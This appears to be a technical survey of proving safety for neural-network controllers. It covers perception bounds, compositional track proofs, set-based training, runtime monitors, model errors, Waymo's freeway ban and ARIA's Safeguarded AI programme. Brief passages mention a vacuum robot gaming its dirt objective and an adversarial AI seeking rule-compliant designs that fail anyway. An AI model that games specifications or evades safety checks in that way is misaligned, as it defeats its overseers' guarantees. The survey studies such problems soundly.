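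These are the strongest results so far for a driving scene in colour, but the problem is easier than the number of cells makes it seem. In the model, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller does not brake, and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. The car would therefore stop in time without braking from 38.7% of the starting states, and would crash from another 31.5% whatever the controller did. The controller's response to the image can affect the outcome only from the remaining 29.8%.

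The proofs also depend on the generator. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it on images from one town in the CARLA driving simulator, and no theorem relates its images to a real camera's. The colour model varies the height of the sun but not the weather or the appearance of the other vehicle. A shiny surface that confuses the real sensor, like those in the racing car's corridor, would be missing from this model too.

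### Statistical bounds joined to a proof

Conformal prediction can bound a perception system's error without a model of the sensor, using labelled readings on which the error is known. With 999 such readings, the bound is the 990th smallest error, and the error on the next reading has at least a 99% probability of falling within it. This holds for any perception network, provided that the next reading comes from the same distribution as the others. A reachability tool can then prove that the control loop is safe for every error within the bound.

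The condition about the distribution is easy to violate. A retrained controller may take the car into different states, which changes the distribution of camera readings even if the camera has not changed.

The probability also applies to a single reading, while a run contains many. If the risks are added up, guaranteeing 99% for a run of 100 decisions requires each reading to stay within its bound with a probability of 99.99%. That takes at least 9,999 labelled readings and usually leads to a much wider bound. One can instead record the largest error in each of many complete runs and use these errors to compute a bound for whole runs, but the worst moments then determine the bound.

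A single bound on perception error for all states can make the proof fail, because perception is often much less accurate in some states than in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and gives each its own bound. An optimiser chooses the regions to make the final safety guarantee as tight as possible. On Mountain Car with camera images, this gave tighter guarantees than earlier methods, whose bounds varied with time instead of state.

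*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops the idea further, because the first version's bounds were still too wide and errors built up quickly during verification. It adds a case study on a tenth-scale racing car, in which a network estimates the car's state from a laser scan, so the proof about control does not have to trace each laser ray.

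### The size of current robot policies

The controller in the colour braking problem has about 220,000 parameters. About 98,000 belong to the part that estimates distance from the image, and the rest to the part that sets the brakes. OpenVLA, a robot policy that Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 32,000 times as many. It maps a camera image and a written instruction to the movements of a robot arm.

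Policies like OpenVLA are transformers, which rely on attention, an operation that weighs each part of the input against the others. Verifiers still bound attention poorly. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating distance in the colour braking problem and gave each about ten GPU-hours.

| Network | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
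| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Attention, large | 1,730,000 | 0.166 m | 10 |

The large attention network was more than twice as accurate as the other two, but the verifier proved far fewer cells safe with it. A designer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept worse perception, which makes the car less safe.

To verify a controller that follows written instructions, somebody would also have to define each instruction formally, a problem that faster verifiers would not solve. For example, proving that a robot obeys "put the cup on the shelf" would require defining the cup, the shelf and the finished task in terms of the plant's state.

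## Splitting the problem and training for provability

Besides using faster tools, developers can make larger problems easier to verify by splitting a long task into pieces that existing tools can handle, or by training a network whose behaviour is easy to bound.

### A track made of known segments

Verisig's proofs about the racing car covered one right turn and seven seconds of driving. To cover whole laps, *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) divides the track into segments, each of which can be a straight or a left or right turn of 90 or 120 degrees. Every corridor is 1.5 m wide.

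Each kind of segment is a mode of a hybrid automaton. When the car crosses the end of a segment, the automaton jumps to the next segment's mode and converts the car's position and heading to coordinates relative to the new segment. The car does not move during the jump. Any kind of segment may follow any other, so the automaton's runs include every possible order of segments.

Each mode has an entry set and an exit set, and the exit set contains only states at the segment's end. The proof for a whole track needs three conditions:

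1. Every state in which the car may start lies in the entry set of its segment.
2. From every state in a segment's entry set, the car reaches that segment's exit set without hitting a wall and without leaving the segment in any other state.
3. Whenever the car passes from an exit set into a new segment, of whatever kind, it arrives in the new segment's entry set.

If all three hold, the car never hits a wall and eventually completes every segment, however long the track is. The proof is by induction on the segments. The car starts in an entry set, travels safely to the exit set, and arrives in the next entry set, where the argument repeats. An invariant proof is also inductive, but each step covers one control period instead of one segment.

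Five kinds of segment can form almost ten million sequences of ten (5¹⁰), but the second condition needs only five proofs, one for each kind. Each proof covers a few seconds of driving, so errors in the computed sets have little time to grow.

### A right turn followed by a straight

Suppose a 90-degree right turn leads into a straight. Let x be the distance from the left wall at the start of a segment, and y the distance past its start line. Ivanov and colleagues' program found the same entry set for all five kinds of segment. The table shows this entry set next to the right turn's exit set, in the turn's own coordinates.

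| | Entry set | Exit set of the right turn |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.75 to 0.83 m | 8 to 8.24 m |
| y | 0 to 0.24 m | 5.67 to 5.75 m |
| Heading, in radians from the x axis | π/2 − 0.0042 to π/2 + 0.002 | −0.0042 to 0.002 |
| Speed | 2.4 m/s | 2.4 m/s |

After the turn, the car drives in the direction of increasing x. The turn's outer wall, at y = 6.5 m, is now on its left, and the straight begins at x = 8 m. The car's distance from the left wall is 6.5 − y, which is 0.75 to 0.83 m, and its distance past the new start line is x − 8, which is 0 to 0.24 m. Its heading relative to the new corridor also covers the same range as before. The car therefore arrives in the entry set of the straight, and the third condition holds.

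If the car could leave the turn at y = 5.60 m, it would enter the straight 0.90 m from the left wall. That position is safe, but it lies outside the entry set, so the proofs could not be chained together.

The entry set is 0.24 m deep because the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds. At 2.4 m/s the car travels 0.24 m in that time, so it may be that far into a new segment before the controller reacts.

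To find the sets, the program simulates many runs from candidate boxes. If a run from an entry box ends outside the exit box, the program enlarges the exit box to include the end point. It treats the passage between segments in the same way. The search fails if a box would have to include a state from which the car crashed. Simulations cannot prove the second condition, so Verisig must check the resulting boxes. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged these boxes slightly to allow for Verisig's approximation errors.

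Straights need a different argument because they can have any length above a minimum. The car may drift out of a narrow band around its usual path and return a few decisions later, so the band is not an invariant. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car reaches a certain set of headings and positions across the corridor, and that it returns to this set after a fixed number of decisions, staying within safe limits and moving forward in between. Repeating this argument covers a straight of any such length, since the scan does not depend on how far along the straight the car is.

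### When the car misjudges the segment

The controller receives 21 laser distances and uses six small networks to infer which segment the car is in. One predicts the kind of segment the car is entering, and each of the other five detects when the car has left one particular kind. The prediction determines which steering network is used.

Near the start of a turn, the corner is at the edge of the scanner's 5 m range, so the turn can look just like a straight segment. A useful proof therefore cannot assume that the predictions are correct. For the second condition, Ivanov and colleagues use Verisig, which analyses the complete controller, including the prediction networks, and accounts for every prediction they might make. A wrong prediction is harmless if the car still reaches the exit set. In simulations, the predictor sometimes predicted the wrong segment far from a turn, but its output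 became correct in time.

### What the proofs took

Only two steering networks were necessary, one for 90-degree right turns and one for 120-degree right turns, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The same networks handle left turns, with the scan and steering mirrored, and the 90-degree network also handles straights. For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks, with up to 256 neurons per layer, on a whole track. None of these networks completed a lap, though a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

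Verisig proved the second condition for all five kinds of segment. For each turn, Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry set into squares with sides of 5 mm.

| Segment | Pieces | Average branches per piece | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| Straight, up to the recurring set | 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
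| Straight, one return to the set | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

The total computation comes to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on an 80-core machine with every core busy. Some pieces took over 60 hours and had more than 70 branches, which arise when a laser ray may hit different walls or the prediction networks may produce different outputs.

Small changes to the problem can greatly shorten verification. If the controller could react at the exact moment the car enters a segment, each turn would need only 20 pieces, and all four turns would take about 210 hours in total. Replacing the laser scanner's readings with the car's exact position and heading cut the total for the two right turns from about 18,000 hours to under four, even though the entry set was about three times as wide.

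### Where the chain breaks

The guarantee covers only tracks built from the five kinds of segment, which excludes a 100-degree turn, a narrower corridor or a parked car. In these cases the prediction network can still only output one of the five kinds, so the car drives on without a guarantee. After that stretch, the guarantee resumes only if the car arrives in an entry set, which is 8 cm wide and covers about a third of a degree of heading.

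The list also restricts how closely turns may follow each other. The local proofs assume that the scan depends only on the current segment. This is plausible for the 90-degree turn, because its inner corner lies 5 m past the start line, which is the limit of the scanner's range. If two turns were closer together, the scanner could detect the second while the car was still driving through the first.

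The proofs are modular along the track but not across the controller's components, so adding a sixth kind of segment takes more than one new proof. The prediction network would have to be retrained with a sixth possible output, and every existing proof of the second condition depends on that network.

The proofs account for prediction errors only under the scanner model, which assumes that every ray returns. The missing rays that caused the real car to crash could also cause errors in the prediction networks. Ivanov and colleagues tested the compositional controller only in simulation.

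### Training on sets of inputs

Ivanov and colleagues found the 120-degree turns hardest partly because they require more drastic steering. The network is then sensitive to small changes in its input, which amplifies the errors in the computed sets. Training can reduce this sensitivity.

Ordinary training computes the network's output for one input at a time and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how bad the output is. Adversarial training searches for a small perturbation of the input that makes the loss large, and trains on that. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, train on all the perturbed inputs at once. Each update has four steps:

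1. Replace the input with a zonotope that contains every input within a distance ε of it in each variable.
2. Propagate the zonotope through the network, as a verifier would. The result is a zonotope that encloses every possible output, with centre c and generators G.
3. Compute the loss (1 − τ)·L(c) + (τ/ε)·‖G‖, where L(c) is the ordinary loss at the centre, ‖G‖ measures the size of the generators, and τ is a number between 0 and 1.
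4. Compute how the loss changes with the centre and with each generator, and adjust the weights accordingly.

The second term pulls every output in the set towards the centre. It penalises the size of the computed set, which is larger than the true one. Training therefore favours weights that make the network less sensitive and the verifier's approximations tighter.

As a minimal example, take a network with a single weight w that outputs u = −wx. It should output −1 when x = 1, and the perturbed inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1, so ε is 0.1. The output set has centre −w and one generator, 0.1w. With half the squared error as the ordinary loss, the total loss is

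(1 − τ)(w − 1)²/2 + τw.

For τ = 0, the best weight is 1 and the outputs span 0.2. For τ = 0.1, the best weight is about 0.89 and the span shrinks to 0.18. The network is less sensitive, but it responds 11% too weakly to the input it was trained on.

Reinforcement learning has no target output. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) builds on DDPG, which was also used to train some of the racing car's controllers. The method surrounds each observed state with a box and computes the set of commands the controller could give for states in the box. Training shrinks this set and raises the long-term reward that DDPG's second network predicts for the set's centre.

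### The navigation benchmark

ARCH-COMP 2026 includes a problem designed to show how training affects verification. A simple robot starts at rest in a square 20 cm wide around the point (3, 3). It has to pass a square obstacle with sides of 1 m and be within half a metre of the origin, in both directions, exactly six seconds later. The controller makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. There are two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, one with ordinary and one with set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

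| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous control) | no result | 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA could verify the ordinary controller only by splitting the problem repeatedly. Wendl and colleagues also tried NNV on a pair of navigation controllers. It verified the set-trained one in 1,903 seconds but could not verify the other.

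CORA's developers invented the training method, which uses CORA's own zonotopes, but it seems to help other tools too. CROWN-Reach became six times faster, although it bounds the network with linear functions instead of zonotopes. The benchmark compares only one pair of controllers, however, and the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

Wendl and colleagues tested more cases, including a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only up and down. They used CORA to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the controller's total reward when its inputs may be wrong by up to ε. Set-trained controllers could be verified for ε up to nine times as large as the other controllers could. Adversarial training protected controllers against the attacks used in training but did not improve the guaranteed reward over ordinary training, so a controller can withstand many attacks and still be just as hard to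 verify.

A set-trained controller still needs a separate proof, unlike the certificates in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. The controller's loss applies to single decisions, and a small set of commands at each decision does not guarantee that the robot avoids the obstacle.

### The price in performance

The one-weight example suggests that set-trained controllers will be more cautious, and Wendl and colleagues observed this. Their most robust quadrotor controller climbed more slowly and reached its goal later than the ordinary one. When input errors are small or absent, set-trained controllers can earn less reward than ordinary ones. Lowering the penalty on the size of the command set recovers some performance but reduces robustness.

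Koller and colleagues measured the trade-off more precisely for image classifiers. The table compares their six-layer network with the same network after adversarial training. An image counts as verified if a single zonotope computation proves that no small perturbation changes the network's correct answer.

| Images | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, set-based training | Verified, set-based training |
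|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.3% | 82.7% | 39.6% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 83.0% | 63.9% | 37.8% |
| 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 28.1% | 16.7% | 0.02% |

The same computation verified none of the images for the adversarially trained networks. Some of those networks' answers are probably robust too, but proving it would take a slower method.

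A larger penalty does not always make a network easier to verify. In one series of tests on handwritten digits, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 89.4% to 94.0% and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6%. Raising τ further to 0.3 lowered the verified share to 88.9% and accuracy to 96.6%.

The training itself takes moderately more computation. On the navigation task, Wendl and colleagues' faster version took 4.4 seconds for ten rounds of training, compared with 2.4 seconds for ordinary training. A version that also propagates sets through the reward-estimating network took 12.4 seconds.

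### Neither method has reached large networks

The steering networks in the compositional proofs and the controllers in the navigation benchmark each have 128 hidden neurons. Composition shortens the time each proof has to cover, but every local proof still has to bound the whole controller, so composition does not help with a network that is too large to analyse over even a few seconds of operation.

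Set-based training could help more with larger networks because it directly reduces the errors that build up from layer to layer, but the evidence so far is discouraging. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the four image sets, it produced almost no verifiable answers, while two older methods that train on intervals reached 3 to 4%. Memory use is also a problem because the zonotopes gain generators in every layer.

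Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with more complicated dynamics. The controller withstood random noise and deliberate attacks better than an ordinary one. They could not prove anything about it, because existing closed-loop tools do not support Hopper's physics.

The two methods could complement each other. A set-trained steering network should make each local proof easier. Shorter tasks are also easier to learn, which might recover some of the performance lost through set-based training.

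### Rewards and counterexamples from a hybrid model

Set-based training makes a network less sensitive but gives it no information about which commands are dangerous. A control envelope contains this information, and Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes using it throughout training. The framework is based on differential game logic, an extension of dL in which an opponent makes some of the choices, such as how another car drives.

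The process starts with a model of the plant and an envelope that a theorem prover has checked. As in VerSAILLE, ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula. This formula is quick to evaluate and has three uses here.

First, it supplies part of the reward, because it can measure how safe a command is as well as whether it is safe. In the example from the first section, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 39.3 m to accelerate safely for another half-second. If the lorry is 42 m away, accelerating has a safety margin of 2.7 m. At 30 m, the margin is −9.3 m. With ordinary rewards, the network would receive a penalty only when the car hit the lorry, about 1.7 seconds after the command, and the training process would have to identify which decision caused the crash. A reward based on the margin penalises the command immediately, even if a safety system then prevents the crash.

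Second, the formula can act as a monitor that replaces unsafe commands with a safe fallback such as braking. Many existing methods use such a monitor during training and restrict the network to actions already known to be safe. Mitsch considers frequent interventions undesirable, so the reward is meant to teach the network to stay within the envelope on its own.

Third, an open-loop verifier checks the trained network against the formula, and further training can focus on the counterexamples. This step worked for Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller, except at very short distances. Mitsch's paper describes the whole framework but reports no experiment, so it is unknown how well the parts work together or how much they reduce performance.

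He leaves open a problem with the network that estimates long-term reward. If it rates a command highly but the envelope excludes it, the estimate may be dangerously optimistic or the envelope may be stricter than necessary, and someone has to determine which before correcting either.

Rewarding only safety is also flawed, because a car that never moves keeps its full safety margin. Mitsch suggests using proofs that the system can reach its goal, for example that a car can get through an intersection with cross-traffic. Such a proof contains either a finite sequence of actions, which the network can learn to imitate, or a function that measures progress. The network could then earn a reward for reaching the goal faster than the strategy in the proof.

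## When the model of the environment is wrong

The dL proof about the car and the lorry assumes that the brakes deliver at least B, that no more than T seconds pass between decisions, and that the lorry stays where it is. On an icy road the brakes may deliver only a quarter of B, in which case the theorem does not apply. Every result about a neural network control system likewise depends on assumptions about the system and its environment.

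A verified system can also cause trouble while meeting its formal requirement. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, its best strategy is to dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Some requirements do harm only when an assumption fails. Requiring a car to stop for any object ahead is sensible if such objects are obstacles. But if the object is a plastic bag drifting over a level crossing, a car that obeys the rule stops on the tracks.

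For a vehicle, it helps to separate five sources of failure.

| Source of failure | On paper | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² | The road is icy, and they manage 2 m/s² |
| Disturbances | Wind changes the acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s² | A stronger gust hits the car on a bridge |
| Other people | The lorry is parked | Its driver reverses |
| Missing events | The road contains a car and a lorry | A ladder falls off the lorry |
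| Specification | The car must never hit anything | It stops in front of an ambulance and stays there |

Engineers can measure braking and wind and adjust the model's values for them, but the model has no variable for the ladder. A proof also cannot show that the specification is wrong, because "desirable behaviour" has no formal definition to compare it with. Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

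### Waymo's cars in a closed lane

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three driverless cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to bypass a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on May 18, and the DMV said restrictions and corrective actions had followed.

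Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. It was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

Waymo says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a theorem that its cars never hit anything could have held throughout, with every assumption satisfied. The cars broke a rule about where they were allowed to drive. Specifying that rule would require defining a closed lane in terms of the model's variables. Cones, signs or a truck with a flashing arrow may mark the closure, but in a traffic break the only indication may be how a patrol car moves. A model can include the position and speed of each of these objects without representing that they signal a closure.

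Construction closures are common and foreseeable, and Waymo had known about the problem since May at the latest, but it is difficult to describe every form a closure can take. The same incident can look like a missing event to the model's author and a specification error to the requirements' author.

No closed-loop proof covers even one trip across a city, and Waymo's evidence for safety comes from driving instead. In its own analyses of more than 100 million driverless miles, the company reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This evidence does not depend on a model of the environment, because the cars drove on real roads with real weather, other drivers and traffic cones.

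But an average over all miles is weak evidence about rare situations. If a kind of failure never occurred in 100 million miles, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it happens less than once every 33 million miles, provided that future driving resembles past driving. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure. Those 100 million miles then include 10,000 such miles, and even a perfect record on them would only show that failures there happen less than once every 3,300 such miles. Past driving is also weaker evidence on a new type of road or after a software update. The DMV acted on a handful of incidents of one kind, too few to change the overall crash rate much.

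### Assuming a worse world

The standard way to keep a proof valid when the model's numbers are wrong is to add a bounded disturbance. The equation for the car's speed becomes v′ = u + w, where u is the command and w can take any value between −W and W at each moment. The proof must then cover a headwind, a tailwind, a slope, worn brakes and any mixture of these, as long as their combined effect stays within W.

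In the worst case, w always pushes the car towards the lorry. The car then brakes at only B − W and accelerates at A + W. With the numbers from the first section (v = 20 m/s, B = 8 m/s², A = 3 m/s² and T = 0.5 s), the required distances grow quickly as W increases.

| Disturbance bound W | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to accelerate for another half-second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 25 m | 39 m |
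| 1 m/s² | 29 m | 45 m |
| 2 m/s² | 33 m | 53 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 80 m |
| 6 m/s² | 100 m | 161 m |
| 8 m/s² | no distance is enough | no distance is enough |

With W = 8, the disturbance can cancel the brakes completely, so no one can prove that a moving car is safe. The crash is a possible behavior of the model, not a product of the loose over-approximations that make reachability tools return "unknown", so a faster computer or a more accurate set representation doesn't help.

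Part of the problem is that the bound allows unrealistic gusts. Real gusts come and go, but w = −W for ten seconds is within the bound, so the proof has to cover it. Also limiting the average of w over a few seconds excludes such cases and allows shorter distances, but it adds another assumption that may be false.

Other people's behaviour can enter the model in the same way, as a range of possible actions. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car starts to brake at 8 m/s² half a second after the front car starts braking. The gap the rear car needs to avoid a collision depends on the hardest the driver in front might brake.

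| Worst behaviour of the car in front | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.3 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 15 m |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 26 m |
| Stops dead, for example by hitting something | 71 m |

If another driver may also cut in at any distance, no gap is large enough to guarantee safety. A model that allows everything people can physically do therefore makes it impossible to prove that a car is safe in traffic, as Seshia and colleagues warned. The modeler has to exclude some possible actions, for instance by assuming that nobody cuts in closer than 15 m. The resulting theorem is that the car does not crash as long as other drivers keep to the assumed limits. This is useful for assigning blame after an accident, but it gives a passenger a weaker guarantee than a theorem without that condition would.

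### Learning the model from data

Carmakers often have a detailed simulator of a vehicle even when they have no equations that a verification tool can handle. DryVR, a tool that Chuchu Fan and colleagues published in 2017, uses such a simulator as part of a hybrid system. The user writes down the modes and the rules for switching between them, and DryVR runs the simulator as a black box for the continuous motion within each mode. Fan and colleagues applied DryVR to emergency braking, lane merging and overtaking, among other examples.

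For each mode, DryVR does the following:

1. It simulates runs from randomly chosen starting states and records how quickly they move apart.
2. It fits a bound of the form K·e^(γt). If two runs start a distance r apart, they should be no more than K·e^(γt)·r apart after t seconds. On a logarithmic scale, this amounts to finding a straight line that lies above all the recorded points.
3. It simulates one run from the middle of the starting set and surrounds it with a tube whose width comes from the bound. The tube should contain every run from the starting set.
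4. If the tube touches an unsafe state, it divides the starting set into smaller pieces and tries again.

The car that starts 40 to 42 m from the lorry at 19 to 20 m/s shows why one run can stand for many. The middle run starts at 41 m and 19.5 m/s, and after half a second of braking the car is 32.25 m away. If step 2 has found that every other run is within 1.25 m of the middle one at that point, the car must be between 31 and 33.5 m away, which is the exact range.

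The bound is the weak point because it comes from samples. In the simplest case, a program measures how much each pair of runs spreads apart and uses the largest value as its bound. With 459 random pairs, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all pairs spread more than that. Reducing the 1% to one in a million takes about 4.6 million pairs, and no number of samples reduces it to zero.

The percentage also depends on how the program sampled the pairs. A controller does not visit states at random, and it may repeatedly steer the car into the few states where the bound is wrong. The perception contracts and conformal bounds for cameras have the same weakness. Since the data come from a simulator, the learned model also omits everything the simulator leaves out.

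If a sensor's error has a known limit, its measurements can give a guaranteed range for a physical quantity instead of a probable one. Suppose a speed sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m/s, and its reading falls from 20.0 to 16.1 m/s during half a second of full braking. The true drop is between 3.7 and 4.1 m/s, so the brakes slow the car at between 7.4 and 8.2 m/s². In a second test the reading falls from 20.0 to 15.9 m/s, which gives a range of 7.8 to 8.6 m/s². If the brakes were equally strong in both tests, their strength is between 7.8 and 8.2 m/s², and a proof that holds for every value in this range also holds for the real car.

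Equal brake strength is again an assumption. If a third test, on a wet road, gives about 5 m/s², no single value fits all three tests. The data then contradict the model, so the engineers know they must change it.

### Checking the model while the car drives

A program in the car can check for such contradictions on every trip. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer originally built ModelPlex for this kind of runtime monitoring, and VerSAILLE uses it to turn a control envelope into a formula. From a dL model, ModelPlex derives formulas that a computer can evaluate while the system runs, along with a proof that they match the model.

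One formula concerns the motion. Suppose that the car measured a distance d and a speed v at the last decision, that the command was u, and that t seconds have passed. If the car has not stopped in the meantime, the model requires

v₂ = v + ut and d₂ = d − vt − ut²/2

for the new speed v₂ and distance d₂, with t no larger than T. Another formula is the envelope itself. At every decision, the monitor works through three steps:

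1. It compares the new measurements with the motion formula.
2. It takes the network's command and tests it against the envelope.
3. If the command fails the test, it tells the car to brake instead.

The safety proof still holds when only the network's command is wrong. Suppose the car is 30 m from the lorry at 20 m/s and the network outputs a command to accelerate. The envelope requires 39.3 m to accelerate, so the monitor overrides the network and the car brakes to a stop within 25 m. The proof covers this fallback because braking is safe in every state inside the invariant. For a system with a simple envelope and a safe fallback, nobody has to analyse the network, so it can have billions of parameters.

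When the motion check fails, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the car is 25.5 m from the lorry, travelling at 20 m/s, when it starts to brake. According to the model, it should slow to 16 m/s after half a second and stop with half a metre to spare. But the road is wet, the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², and the monitor measures 17.5 m/s. The monitor has correctly detected that the model is wrong, but the car now needs 30.6 m to stop and has 16.1 m left. The only fallback is the same weak braking, so the car hits the lorry at 12 m/s.

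An earlier warning would have left time to slow down, but the monitor may be unable to give one. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² works as well on a wet road as on a dry one, so the measurements match the model until the first emergency stop. A cautious designer could test the brakes from time to time, use the windscreen wipers as a sign of rain, or prove the envelope for 5 m/s² from the start and accept longer gaps.

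The monitor also has to accept small deviations between sensor readings and the model, and the proof has to allow for them. A strict equation would fail at almost every step, because a measured speed of 16.02 m/s is not exactly 16. The car brakes for no reason if the tolerance is too small, and the monitor misses a slow loss of braking power if it is too large.

A monitor can only check what the model contains. A motion check might have caught some of the sudden jumps in the laser readings that made the racing car crash. But a car driving at a steady speed into a closed lane passes the check, because every object it tracks moves as physics predicts.

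The fallback needs a model as well. Braking is always safe for the toy car because nothing is behind it. On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop. A better fallback for the car might pull over to the hard shoulder, but proving it safe requires a model of the shoulder and the cars in the next lane. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a design in which engineers certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as a single system, but that guarantee would also depend on a model.

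### Extending the approach to AI in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using the same kind of argument for AI systems that do much more than steer a vehicle. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the car, these would be the hybrid automaton, the condition d > 0, and KeYmaera X or a reachability tool.

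Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a world model that cannot predict everything exactly. It may contain probabilities, and it may give only a range for some of them. The result could then be an upper bound on the risk instead of a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. One of their examples is a machine that synthesises DNA or RNA, where the proof would bound the risk that a given sequence has harmful uses.

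Critics consider such proofs infeasible for the threats that matter most. Researchers have no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology that a proof tool could use, and their rules for human behaviour are even less complete. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which researchers had stripped to the minimum number of genes.

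Even a perfect set of rules would need starting conditions. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the organ, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. A reachability tool can start from a range of states when the exact state is unknown, but the ranges for a human body would be so wide that the computed sets would include almost any outcome.

Even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is correct, a buyer also needs to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Ammann lists this among the field's unsolved problems, because a proof is useful only to people who have reason to believe it applies to their system.

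Defenders reply that engineers have never needed a complete model of physics to build bridges that seldom collapse. They use approximate formulas, known material properties and safety margins. This record is limited evidence for the proposal, because those methods were made for designers who want the bridge to stand, while the proposal is meant to protect against AI systems that try to cause failures. Such a system could search for a bridge design that satisfies every rule but fails in a way the rules do not cover.

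A stronger reply is to choose properties that need only a simple model. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a regulator. The proof would then cover cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, and would need no model of biology. This seems much more feasible, but it would prove only that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe to sign.

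Dalrymple agrees with critics that verifying a real system requires dividing its infinitely many states into finitely many groups, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintains that a program can compute a sound bound on a probability in finite time, even for a model with a continuous range of states.

One way to do this is to divide the states into cells and compute, for each cell, a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving to each other cell in one step. Suppose the chance of entering an unsafe cell is between 0.0001 and 0.001 per step, whichever safe cell the system is in. The risk over 100 steps is then at most 9.5%. With smaller cells, the range might narrow to 0.0001–0.0002, which would lower the bound to 2%. The first bound is correct, but it may be too high for anyone to approve the system. Dalrymple considers this an acceptable way to fail, because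 the system stays out of use.

This answers the objection about infinitely many states, but the bound is guaranteed to hold only for the model. If the model omits something that raises the true chance of failure to 0.01 per step, the risk of failure over 100 steps is about 63%.

Dalrymple also expects existing model checkers, the programs that search all states of such a model, to scale badly. He wants powerful AI to guide the search for a proof, which could then combine many kinds of argument instead of relying on one huge division into cells. This requires a framework for building large world models out of smaller ones, which he considers the hard part. He and his critics therefore agree that modelling is the main obstacle, but disagree about whether anyone can overcome it in time.

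AI systems that modify themselves are also difficult to verify. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove about its own reliability. Russell and colleagues point out that an AI system based on such a formal system therefore can't verify, in the obvious way, a successor that uses the same reasoning.

### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has run since mid-2024. Dalrymple was its first director. Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

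By late 2026, Dalrymple had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models, and ARIA had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

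ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, systems that combine software with physical processes, like the vehicles discussed so far. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that first-round projects will run to completion and that the new focus is cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in 2027.

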